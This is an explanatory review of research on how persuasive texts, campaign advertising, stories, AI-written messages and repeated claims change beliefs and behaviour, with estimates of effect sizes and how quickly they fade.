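# How persuasive text and sustained messaging change beliefs and behaviour, and what this implies for AI persuasion

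## What persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Persuasion means changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. Advertisers, preachers, political campaigns and governments practise it, and researchers in psychology, economics and political science have tried for about a century to measure how well it works. Chatbots can now argue with millions of people at once, which makes it more urgent to know whether words alone, delivered often enough or well enough, can change what large numbers of people think and do.

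A belief is what someone takes to be true, for instance that a pension fund will run out of money in 2040. An attitude is how strongly someone favours or opposes something, such as a tax rise to refill the fund. Behaviour is what the person does, such as voting, donating, buying or staying at home. One often does not lead to the next. People can learn that the fund is failing and still dislike the tax, or like the tax and never vote.

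Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. It overlaps with persuasion as defined here, and much of the research does not try to separate the two. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of field evidence by two economists, uses the word for both the informative and uninformative parts of a message, and excludes only payments, coercion and other influence that does not work through messages. The practical reason is that an experiment measures how far people moved, and the result looks the same whether a true statistic or an invented one moved them. Sometimes the design of an experiment can help separate these influences. In one trial described in the review, economists varied the letters that a South African lender sent to its customers, changing the interest rate on offer and also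 features such as the picture on the page. The picture had a large effect on how many people took a loan, although it gave them no reason to borrow. Influences are harder to separate in a free-flowing conversation, because the facts, flattery and framing arrive together. Researchers need separate evidence about whether the claims were true and whether the persuader hid its purpose before they can call the conversation manipulative.

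### From message to action

In the late 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire set out the steps between a message and a change in behaviour. A person must receive the message, pay attention to it, understand it, accept it, retain the new opinion and act on it. Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If a generous 80% of people got through each of the six steps, 26% of the audience would act on the message. At 50% a step, fewer than 2% would.

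"Retain" here means that people keep the changed opinion, even if they forget the arguments behind it. Experimenters have often found little relation between how much of a message people remember and how much it changed their opinions.

John Zaller, a political scientist, reduced the chain to two steps in 1992: people receive a message, and then they accept it or not. Those who follow politics closely receive the most messages but know enough to resist the ones that clash with their views, while those who ignore politics are easier to persuade but harder to reach. The people who change their minds are therefore often those who follow politics moderately. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied this model to AI and pointed out that nearly all existing tests had skipped the first step. Participants in a laboratory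 receive the message because the researcher shows it to them, whereas political campaigns spend heavily on advertising, phone calls and door-knocking just to reach people.

A hypothetical example shows how much the first step matters. Suppose a message has a strong effect, raising support for a policy by 10 percentage points (from 40% to 50%, for example) among people who take it in. A campaign sends it to all one million voters in a city, a fifth of them open it, and half of those read it. The message then wins 10,000 new supporters among its 100,000 readers, which raises support across the city by 1 point. If half of that increase fades before election day, half a point is left.

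A dull message that raises support by only 2 percentage points still wins 12,000 supporters if it runs on a channel with 600,000 attentive viewers. The 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues this more generally: high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. It is less clear what should count as reach for chatbots, because a popular assistant has its users' attention every day, but mostly for tasks such as finding recipes, editing spreadsheets and doing homework.

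### Experiments in surveys and in ordinary life

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers assign paid participants a message or a conversation and question them about the topic. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports studies with a typical design. Each participant was given a random political issue, answered three questions about it on a 0 to 100 scale, and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk with a language model or to read a fixed text that a model had written. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again.

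The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes other studies that use a seven-point scale, a simulated vote, or agreement before and after a live debate. To compare results from different scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 20, an effect of half a standard deviation is 10 points.

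Another, cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems to them. Chen and colleagues warn against it because such ratings rarely match the message's effect on attitudes. They say OpenAI relied mainly on these ratings when it classed its o1 model as a medium risk for political persuasion.

A field experiment also uses random assignment, but takes place in people's ordinary lives. Researchers might send a leaflet to some households and not others, then look at how people in both groups voted or what they bought. In a natural experiment, researchers study an event they did not arrange, such as a government announcement, instead of assigning people to groups. They compare opinion before and after the event, or compare people who heard about it with people who didn't. This is more realistic, but the cause is less certain because people who hear the news differ in other ways from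 those who miss it.

These methods have long produced different results. By the 1950s, experiments had found many messages that changed their audiences' opinions, while surveys of real campaigns found that hardly anyone changed sides. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe two famous studies that followed American voters through presidential campaigns. The studies found that after months of intensive messages, most people held their original views more firmly, and very few had switched party.

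Carl Hovland, a psychologist who had run persuasion experiments for much of his career, argued in 1959 that experimenters and survey researchers were both right about the situations they studied. An experiment has a captive audience, whereas people at home choose what to read and tend to choose what they already agree with. Experimenters also pick issues on which opinions can change, while survey researchers ask about deep attachments, such as party. Experimenters measure the effect soon after the message, before it can fade. And people outside the laboratory discuss the message with family and friends, who may reinforce or undo its effect.

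Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, tested this gap by comparing the effects of the same information in surveys and in the news. They used the 2007 report on the finances of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In March, before the report came out, they showed randomly chosen members of two national samples a short passage with the main facts they expected it to contain, chiefly that Medicare's reserves would run out in 2018. The trustees announced their findings in April, and the press covered them. Barabas and Jerit did the same with a new citizenship test in 2008. In the surveys, the information increased knowledge and shifted attitudes. The real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. They did affect people who had probably seen the coverage, but less than the survey passages did, and sometimes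 in the opposite direction. So people missing the message explains only part of the gap.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, made a tighter comparison, with random assignment in both the laboratory and the field. They drew 12,000 registered voters from around Tallahassee, Florida, and offered half of them $30 to come to a university computer room, where some read four stories from the local newspaper. Of the other half, 3,000 received a free Sunday subscription that contained the same stories, followed by a questionnaire in the post. The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, especially on opinions directly related to the stories. Jerit and colleagues suggest three causes: laboratory participants can hardly avoid the message and have few distractions, they know they are being studied, and they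 answer within minutes. The difference in delay seems to matter, because the gap in effects narrowed when the delays in the two settings were more similar.

### The persuasion rate

Field studies have a further complication, because many people assigned to receive a message never see it. Suppose a campaign posts a leaflet to a randomly chosen half of a town's voters. Of these, 50% see it, and nobody in the other half does. Afterwards, 43% of the voters who were sent the leaflet support the campaign's proposal, compared with 40% of those who were not.

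The 3-point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to receive the leaflet, including those who never saw it. If being on the mailing list changed people's minds only through the leaflet, the whole difference comes from the half who saw it. The average effect on them is therefore 3 points divided by 0.50, or 6 points.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow go one step further. Among the people reached, about 40% would have supported the proposal anyway and were not available to convince. The persuasion rate is the share of the remainder whom the message won over:

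persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced

Here that is 0.03 / 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.10, or 10%. The effect of the same leaflet is therefore 3, 6 or 10 depending on the measure, and all three figures are correct.

The persuasion rate can be much higher than the change in turnout. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine letters urging people to vote that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the targeted voters received a letter, and 80% were going to vote regardless, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. Their real example is a 1998 election in New Haven, where door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. The canvassers reached only 27% of their assigned households, so the 2.4-point difference corresponds to a persuasion rate of 15.6%. Mailed cards with the same content had a persuasion rate of 1.0%.

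The formula needs a yes-or-no outcome, so studies that use attitude scales stop at the second step. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued covertly and found an intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 standard deviations. The paper divides this by a 51-percentage-point difference in exposure, which gives an effect of roughly 0.07 standard deviations for those reached.

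Estimated persuasion rates can also be too low or too high. Where researchers don't know how many people received a message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone assigned to it did, which makes the resulting rate a lower bound. Researchers also usually use the control group to estimate the share of people already convinced. If some of the control group saw the message too, that share comes out too high, and so does the persuasion rate. Suppose 40% of people favour a proposal, and a broadcast convinces half of the others who see it. If everyone in the treatment group and half of the control group see it, support will be 70% in the treatment group and 55% in the control group. Treating that 55% as the share already convinced gives a persuasion rate of 0.15 / 0.50 / 0.45, or 67%, when the true rate is 50%. Jun and Lee (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that the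 usual measure often overstates the causal rate, which they define as the chance that a person who would not have acted without the message acts because of it.

### Two expectations about AI

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that persuasion is limited by personalised interaction time. A friend or partner probably shapes someone's views far more than any advertisement does, although Barnes conceded that good data on this are hard to find. A company with a chatbot can provide something close to a friend for every voter, which would be impossible with people. On this argument, the chatbot could be persuasive without arguing better than a person, as long as it spent many hours with someone as a companion, tutor or assistant. Barnes's benchmark for moderately competent persuasion was that, after some months of free use, a person would have even odds of having bonded with an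 AI persona that sways their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. She rated the danger as perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems that escape human control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, had written about "persuasion tools" the year before. His list included software that analyses audiences, news feeds, chatbots, and a "coach" that tells a human persuader what to say next. He expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, but he worried that modest gains would add up across a population, and that a system with access to millions of conversations could find out what works much faster than past propagandists could. In a reply to Barnes, he emphasised a more mundane possibility, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda perhaps twice as effective. Most of that would work by controlling what reaches people,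 the first link of the chain.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives reasons to expect much less. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* he argues that humans cannot be gullible by nature, because if they were, speakers would have exploited listeners until they stopped listening, and communication would not have survived. People check what they hear against what they already believe, and they weigh the speaker's competence and motives. When in doubt, they mostly keep the opinion they had. On this view, propaganda and advertising usually fail, and their apparent successes tend to come from telling people what they were already inclined to think. Many of the wild beliefs that do spread have little effect on believers' behaviour.

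Barnes and Mercier disagree less than they seem to. Barnes used an evolutionary argument similar to Mercier's and did not expect a short exchange with an untrusted stranger to change anything important in a person's life. Mercier accepts that good arguments and sources that have earned trust can change minds. They disagree about whether people become less vigilant after months of useful answers from a machine that has been right about many small things, or stay vigilant when the conversation turns to politics. If Barnes is right, the effect of an AI persuader should grow with hours of contact. Mercier's account suggests that contact time alone will have little effect, and that a chatbot will persuade people roughly to the extent that they find its reasons good.

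## What a single text or advertisement changes

Newspaper opinion pieces, or op-eds, have produced some of the largest effects of a single text in political research. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly gave each person one of five published op-eds or nothing. All five op-eds took libertarian positions, such as replacing the federal tax code with a flat tax or giving veterans vouchers for private health care. Most readers spent two to four minutes on their op-ed, and then everyone answered the same questions about all five issues.

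The op-eds moved readers towards the author's view by 0.43 points (climate change) to 0.92 points (Wall Street) on seven-point scales. The *Errata* to the paper gives the average effect, across all the questions on each issue, as 0.52 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise agreement with the author from 50% among people who read nothing to about 70% among readers. Democrats moved somewhat less than Republicans, but in the same direction. A second sample of 2,181 journalists, legislative staff, academics and financiers moved by 0.28 standard deviations, about half as much.

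People in a survey may guess what the researcher hopes to hear, so the follow-ups matter more than the first answers. Coppock and his co-authors questioned the online sample again after 10 and 30 days without showing them the op-ed again. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and almost all of that half was still there on day 30. This is odd, because an effect that kept halving every 10 days would have fallen to an eighth by then. Coppock and colleagues suggest that the first measurement included both a temporary effect, from considerations the op-ed had just brought to mind, and a lasting one, from what readers had learned. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the results.

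Even so, a single op-ed hardly affects national opinion. Coppock and his co-authors estimate that a successful one reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. They also think the effects they measured are likely an upper bound, since survey participants are a captive audience.

### Why election campaigns move people less

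Election advertising has much smaller effects, even on people who have agreed to watch it. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 people either a car insurance commercial, as a placebo, or one or two of 49 real campaign advertisements, and questioned them immediately afterwards. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

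Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little evidence for the common explanation that average effects are small because a message works very well on some people and backfires on others. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. They also point out that publishing only the statistically significant results could easily have given the opposite impression. Readers would have seen one advertisement that backfired by nearly half a point and another that succeeded by more than 0.4 points, and theorists would have tried to explain the difference.

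*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments on campaign mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising with nine new ones. In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The most optimistic estimate consistent with the data is one in 175. The new experiments compared voters who had talked to a canvasser about the candidates with voters who had talked to one about something else, so everyone in the comparison had answered the door. Talking about the candidates had no detectable effect close to the election either.

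So failure to reach people cannot be the whole explanation. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard most of the facts and arguments they care to remember. Voters also know each candidate's party, which decides the vote for most of them. They hear from both sides, so one more leaflet can hardly bring to mind something that the news has not. By contrast, few people have a settled opinion on how to pay for railways, and the op-ed readers had no party label to guide them and were not given a reply from the other side. Climate change was probably the most familiar and partisan of the five issues, and the op-ed on it had the smallest effect in the online sample, although five issues are too few to prove much.

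Elections without party labels help separate these explanations. In ballot measures, where voters decide directly on a law, campaign contact moved the vote by an average of 3.2 points. Most of these contests were competitive, which suggests that opposing messages alone do not cancel a campaign's effect. In primaries, where voters choose among candidates of the same party, the average was 4.5 points, but the margin of error includes zero. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races and then left leaflets about other contests. The conversations had no detectable effect. The leaflet for a state Supreme Court race, where the ballot did not list parties, raised support for the favoured candidate by 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 9 percentage points, although this estimate is also imprecise.

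Timing also matters. In late August 2016, the same organisation's canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but the effect had vanished by election day. Even in August, the same visits had no effect on support for Hillary Clinton. Voters presumably knew far more about her and Donald Trump than about a Senate challenger.

Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out could explain why polls stay flat during a campaign. This old objection does not explain these results, because the opposing campaign did not know which voters were in the control group and so could not respond to one group only. A more serious limit is that the experiments measure the effect of one additional contact, not what would happen if one side stopped campaigning altogether or a candidate changed position. Kalla and Broockman also found possible exceptions, where a candidate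 held unusually unpopular views and the opposing campaign spent heavily on finding voters who would object to them.

Later work is consistent with these findings. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found a small effect on the Democratic share of precinct votes. Even a small effect is worth paying for in a close race. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade, but that campaigns can use experiments to find the more persuasive ones. This mainly benefits those who can afford to show the best advertisements to a great many people.

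### How quickly advertising wears off

The best-known measurement of how quickly an advertisement's effect fades comes from Texas. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in January 2006 with about $2 million of television and radio advertising for Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign. The campaign let researchers randomise the start dates and the volume of television advertising in each media market, and pollsters telephoned voters every day. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points in weeks when the television advertisements ran. A week later the effect was -0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio had no significant effect.

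J-PAL calculates that at the maximum volume the campaign paid less than $5 for each voter it won over, but those voters did not stay persuaded until the election.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how fast the effects of political advertisements fade by matching advertising records to surveys and votes. In the 2000 presidential election, half of an advertisement's effect was gone after about four days, but a small part lasted at least six weeks. Advertisements from the final week produced about half of the total effect still present on election day. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the initial effects were larger, but half had gone within one or two days and none lasted in the long run. These short-lived shifts did show up in actual votes, so a campaign can benefit from an effect that lasts only a few days if it advertises just before the election.

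Hill and colleagues explain the decay by distinguishing two ways people form opinions. Some people judge a message when they receive it and remember that judgment, sometimes after they have forgotten the message. Others keep no such judgment and, when a pollster asks, form an opinion from whatever comes to mind, so their opinion changes back once they forget the advertisement. Most people seem to respond to campaign advertising in the second way, especially late in a campaign, because those who think hard about politics have usually decided by then.

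This may be why the effects of op-eds last longer, since a person who spends three minutes following an argument about veterans' health care has done more of the judging. The effects of other written arguments can fade sooner. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study of 2,588 people, 32% of the effect of a single message about climate change remained after one week.

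### Giving money and eating meat

The op-ed experiments measured opinions. To test whether an argument changes behaviour, researchers have to give people a decision to make. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared philosophical arguments for donating with a story about a child whose life donations had improved. In these tests, the stories raised donations, but ordinary philosophical arguments did not.

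Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, wondered whether they were bad at writing arguments, so they offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, for an argument that would persuade people to give money away without using a story or vivid emotion. They received about 100 entries, tried out 20 of them on about 2,500 people, and tested the best five again on new participants. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 and decided beforehand how much of it to give away. People who had read a passage from a school science textbook gave $2.58 on average, while those who had read one of the five arguments gave average amounts between $3.32 and $3.98, depending on the argument.

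In the winning entry, the philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer explained that $25 can prevent a person from going blind, and asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. Their entry beat the other four finalists, but by a margin small enough to be luck. In a later test of 90 entries on about 9,000 people, readers donated more after arguments that mentioned children or particular hardships, and less after appeals to their self-interest. That comparison is tentative because the entries differed in many ways and only about 100 people read each one.

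An increase of $1.40 is large relative to a base of $2.58. But participants were giving away part of a possible windfall, minutes after reading why they should. The contest did not measure whether they later gave any of their own money.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Both groups read an article, could watch a related video and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others (UC Riverside, 2020).

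The researchers then checked campus dining records, which do not rely on self-reports. Meat's share of purchases fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the subject and did not change among the others. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, an account of an early version of the study, there was no sign of a rebound during the two months of records. Students may have eaten meat off campus instead.

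In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 730 students in three classes read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Faunalytics, which summarises research for animal advocates, notes that dining-hall purchases again moved in the same direction as opinions.

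These results are impressive for so little teaching, but the article was only part of the teaching. A discussion among classmates lets people raise objections and notice what their peers think, and neither study can show how much the text would have done alone. The researchers also chose a favourable topic, partly because students' opinions about meat vary widely and seem easy to change.

### News reports about suicide

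The most serious evidence that media content can affect behaviour concerns suicide. In a 2020 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by an average of 13% in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's death by suicide. They found no clear association between general reporting on suicide and the number of deaths.

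Researchers cannot ethically assign people to see such coverage, so they rely on natural experiments, comparing deaths before and after it. The comparison is fairly informative because the timing of a celebrity's death has little to do with existing trends. But it measures the effect of a wave of coverage across many outlets, not of reading one article. The outcome is also too rare for a survey experiment with a few thousand people to detect. A message can do great harm even if it affects almost no one in its audience, provided the audience is large and includes people already in danger.

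Coverage can also help. A later meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler's group, this time of randomised trials, found that stories about people who had come through a suicidal crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable audience members. Media guidelines therefore encourage reporting on recovery and sources of help, and discourage sensational coverage.

### Stories and whole books

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". An absorbed reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing their surroundings. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock developed a questionnaire to measure this and had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a young girl in a shopping centre. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, including those about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Labelling the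 story as fiction made little difference. The proposed explanation is that absorbed readers have neither the attention nor the wish to argue back.

Researchers can decide who reads a story but not who gets absorbed in it. People who already fear violent strangers may find a story about one more gripping, so absorption could be partly a result of the beliefs it seems to cause.

There is stronger evidence for the effect of the stories themselves. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled experiments that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. They found correlations of 0.17 with beliefs, 0.19 with attitudes, 0.17 with intentions and 0.23 with behaviour, the last from only five studies. These are equivalent to effects of about 0.35 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is similar to the effect of the op-eds and well above that of a presidential campaign advertisement.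 This does not show that stories persuade better than arguments in general. A 2015 meta-analysis by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistical evidence had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

Almost all of these experiments use short texts or videos. There is very little causal evidence on whole books, although people tend to name books when they talk about reading that changed their lives. The essay *The Social Psychology of Veganism* describes two relevant studies. In one, university students who read a book by the food writer Michael Pollan learned a good deal but barely changed their behaviour, and most of the changes had disappeared a year later. In the other, Polish and Italian high school students who read fiction about animal welfare changed their attitudes for about a week but were no more inclined to donate.

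Personal testimony cannot fill this gap. Suppose 100,000 people buy a book about veganism, and 4,000 of them become vegan within a year. Many bought it because they were already considering the change, and perhaps 3,000 would have made it anyway. All 4,000 may sincerely say that the book converted them, which would overstate its effect fourfold. The 96,000 who did not become vegan rarely write to the author. Only a comparison with similar people who did not get the book could show how many it converted. Researchers running such an experiment would have to persuade people to finish a book they had not chosen, and would miss the eager readers on whom it might work best.

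### Texts written by AI

Experiments on AI-written texts first tested whether a machine could match a human writer. In a study published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to write articles making the same claims as six pieces of real covert propaganda, most of it from Russia or Iran. They tested the articles on 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article on a claim, 24.4% agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Among people not already convinced, this gives persuasion rates of 30% for the original propaganda and 25% for GPT-3's articles. The difference largely disappeared when a person improved the instructions to the model or removed its weaker articles.

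These effects are large, probably because, as with the op-eds, most Americans had never thought about the claims. Hui Bai and colleagues tested messages about better-known policies, including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons, in three experiments with 4,829 people. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved opinion by only a few points on a 0 to 100 scale, about as much as messages written by members of the public.

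For a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write messages on ten American political issues, and tested the messages on almost 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but each increase in size brought a smaller gain. Their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the best models already did nearly perfectly. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had found that GPT-4's messages worked no better when the model tailored them to the reader's age, politics and other characteristics.

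The larger models in these tests are now old, and size is only one way to improve a model. More recently, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. For a single text, the main advantage of a model that matches a human writer is that it saves money. Coppock and his co-authors asked around and found that having an op-ed written and placed cost $5,000 to $25,000, depending partly on the newspaper's prestige. A language model can now write the op-ed for almost nothing, but that does not get it published in a newspaper with half a million readers.

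## What repetition adds

A language model that cannot get an op-ed into a newspaper can still repeat the op-ed's claims in thousands of posts, comments and conversations. How much this achieves depends on how further exposure affects someone who has already seen a claim. Psychologists can describe the effect fairly precisely for one outcome, whether people judge the claim to be true.

### The illusory truth effect

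*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the original experiment. The researchers gave people 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, chosen to be too obscure for most college students to know. They included the true statement that lithium is the lightest metal and the false one that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. Participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false, then came back for two more sessions at two-week intervals. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Participants became more certain that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, even though nobody had given them any evidence in the meantime. Their ratings of the other statements did not change.

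Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. Most later experiments use two sessions. In the first, participants read a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a list that mixes old statements with new ones. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 51 studies and measured the effect in two ways. On average, participants rated old statements 0.53 standard deviations truer than new ones, and 0.39 standard deviations truer than they had rated the same statements the first time.

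Those figures are probably somewhat too high. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After they corrected for this, the estimated effect was 0.37 standard deviations.

The usual explanation is processing fluency, which means how easily the mind takes something in. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth, which often works because true statements tend to recur. Ease seems to matter even without repetition, since people also rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speech is easy to understand. The effect can reverse when participants have learned to associate ease with falsehood. A compatible theory is that repetition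 strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so that "capybara" and "marsupial" seem to belong together. Under both theories a paraphrase could also work, because it keeps the meaning, but under the fluency theory an exact copy should work best because it is the easiest to process. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact copies and paraphrases, although only 16 of their 366 effect estimates involved paraphrases.

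### The shape of the curve

Almost all of these experiments repeated statements three times or fewer. But in the second experiment in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), 57 people saw trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a session of about an hour. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and some new ones.

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating (1 to 6) | Change per extra showing |
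|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.07 |
| 18 | 4.72 | -0.01 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.02 |

A single earlier showing produced half of the total gain, and the last 18 showings produced less than a tenth of it. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 showings are small enough to be due to chance.

Hassan and Barber found that a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of the number of encounters adds the same amount, fits such ratings better than a straight line. If each doubling adds 0.25 points, the total gain is 0.25 points after the second encounter, 0.5 after the fourth, 0.75 after the eighth, 1 after the sixteenth and 1.25 after the thirty-second. The sixteen encounters from the 17th to the 32nd together add only as much as the second. The ratings in the table rose faster at the start than a logarithmic curve does, and flattened sooner.

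A fixed number of messages therefore has more total effect when spread across many people than when repeated to a few. On Hassan and Barber's figures, showing a claim once to each of 27 people changes ratings by nearly 14 times as much in total as showing it 27 times to one person.

The effect also lasts at least a month, although it shrinks over time. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw a set of statements. Repeated statements had an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and the difference was present at all four tests. The television advertisements for Rick Perry lost their effect within a week, but they were competing with everything else voters heard about Perry, whereas people rarely hear competing claims about trivia such as facts about capybaras.

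### Where the effect is weak

Political claims are more like news headlines than trivia, and repetition has a smaller effect for headlines. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.17 standard deviations for headlines, compared with 0.41 for standard statements. They suggest that readers may be more cautious about anything that looks like a social media post.

The effect of repetition also depends on what people are doing when they first meet a claim. It was 0.42 standard deviations when the first task had nothing to do with truth, and 0.10 when participants had to judge each statement's truth straight away. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but when researchers told participants that particular statements were false or came from an unreliable source, repeated statements ended up seeming less true than new ones. Just attaching a "false"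 or "disputed" label had no reliable effect. The comparison between kinds of warning rests on few studies.

In 2018, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested actual fake-news headlines from the 2016 American election. As Hassan and Barber recount, people found a headline more believable if they had seen it before, even when it carried a warning tag or clashed with their politics. Pennycook's group found no such increase for wildly implausible statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, but Lisa Fazio and colleagues later did. They argued that the effect is hard to detect when nearly everyone gives a statement the lowest possible rating, because few people are close enough to believing it for a small increase in belief to change their rating. On either result, repetition makes uncertain claims more credible, but almost everybody still finds absurd ones absurd.

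### Judged truth, liking and action

Repetition also makes people like things more. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere exposure effect, in which people come to prefer a neutral, unfamiliar thing, such as a shape or a name, after seeing it several times. A meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite found that liking rises until about 62 exposures and then declines. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most experiments on illusory truth measure only how true people think a statement is, so they cannot rule out that repetition makes the statement seem better in every way, not only truer.

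Neither effect necessarily changes what people do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* describes an experiment in which people saw invented headlines about COVID-19 vaccines once or several times. Repetition raised the perceived accuracy of the anti-vaccine headlines by 0.33 standard deviations but had no effect on whether people intended to be vaccinated. Most of them presumably had other reasons for their decision that outweighed one slightly more credible headline.

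People may share a claim without believing it. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of the psychology of misinformation, describes a study by Daniel Effron and Medha Raj in which people saw the same headlines, labelled as false, up to four times. Repetition made sharing the headlines seem less unethical, even to people who did not believe them. If this makes people more willing to share, repetition could spread a claim further without convincing the people who pass it on.

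### When repetition wears out

A speech in favour of a policy gives people a reason to argue, unlike a statement about a giraffe's pregnancy. In 1979 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had people listen to the same persuasive message one, three or five times in succession. Agreement was highest after three hearings and lower after five. When participants listed their thoughts, the number of objections fell at first and then rose. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of the study, adds that, as in many other experiments, agreement had almost no relation to how many arguments people could recall. Cacioppo and Petty argued that a second and third hearing give people time to appreciate the arguments, but that after that they grow bored or irritated and start looking for faults.

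Advertisers call this decline wear-out. Schmidt and Eisend, in *Advertising Repetition* (2015), pooled experiments on advertisements and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. The peak probably comes later than in Cacioppo and Petty's study because an advertisement is short and takes little effort to follow, while hearing a whole argument five times in a row is tiresome.

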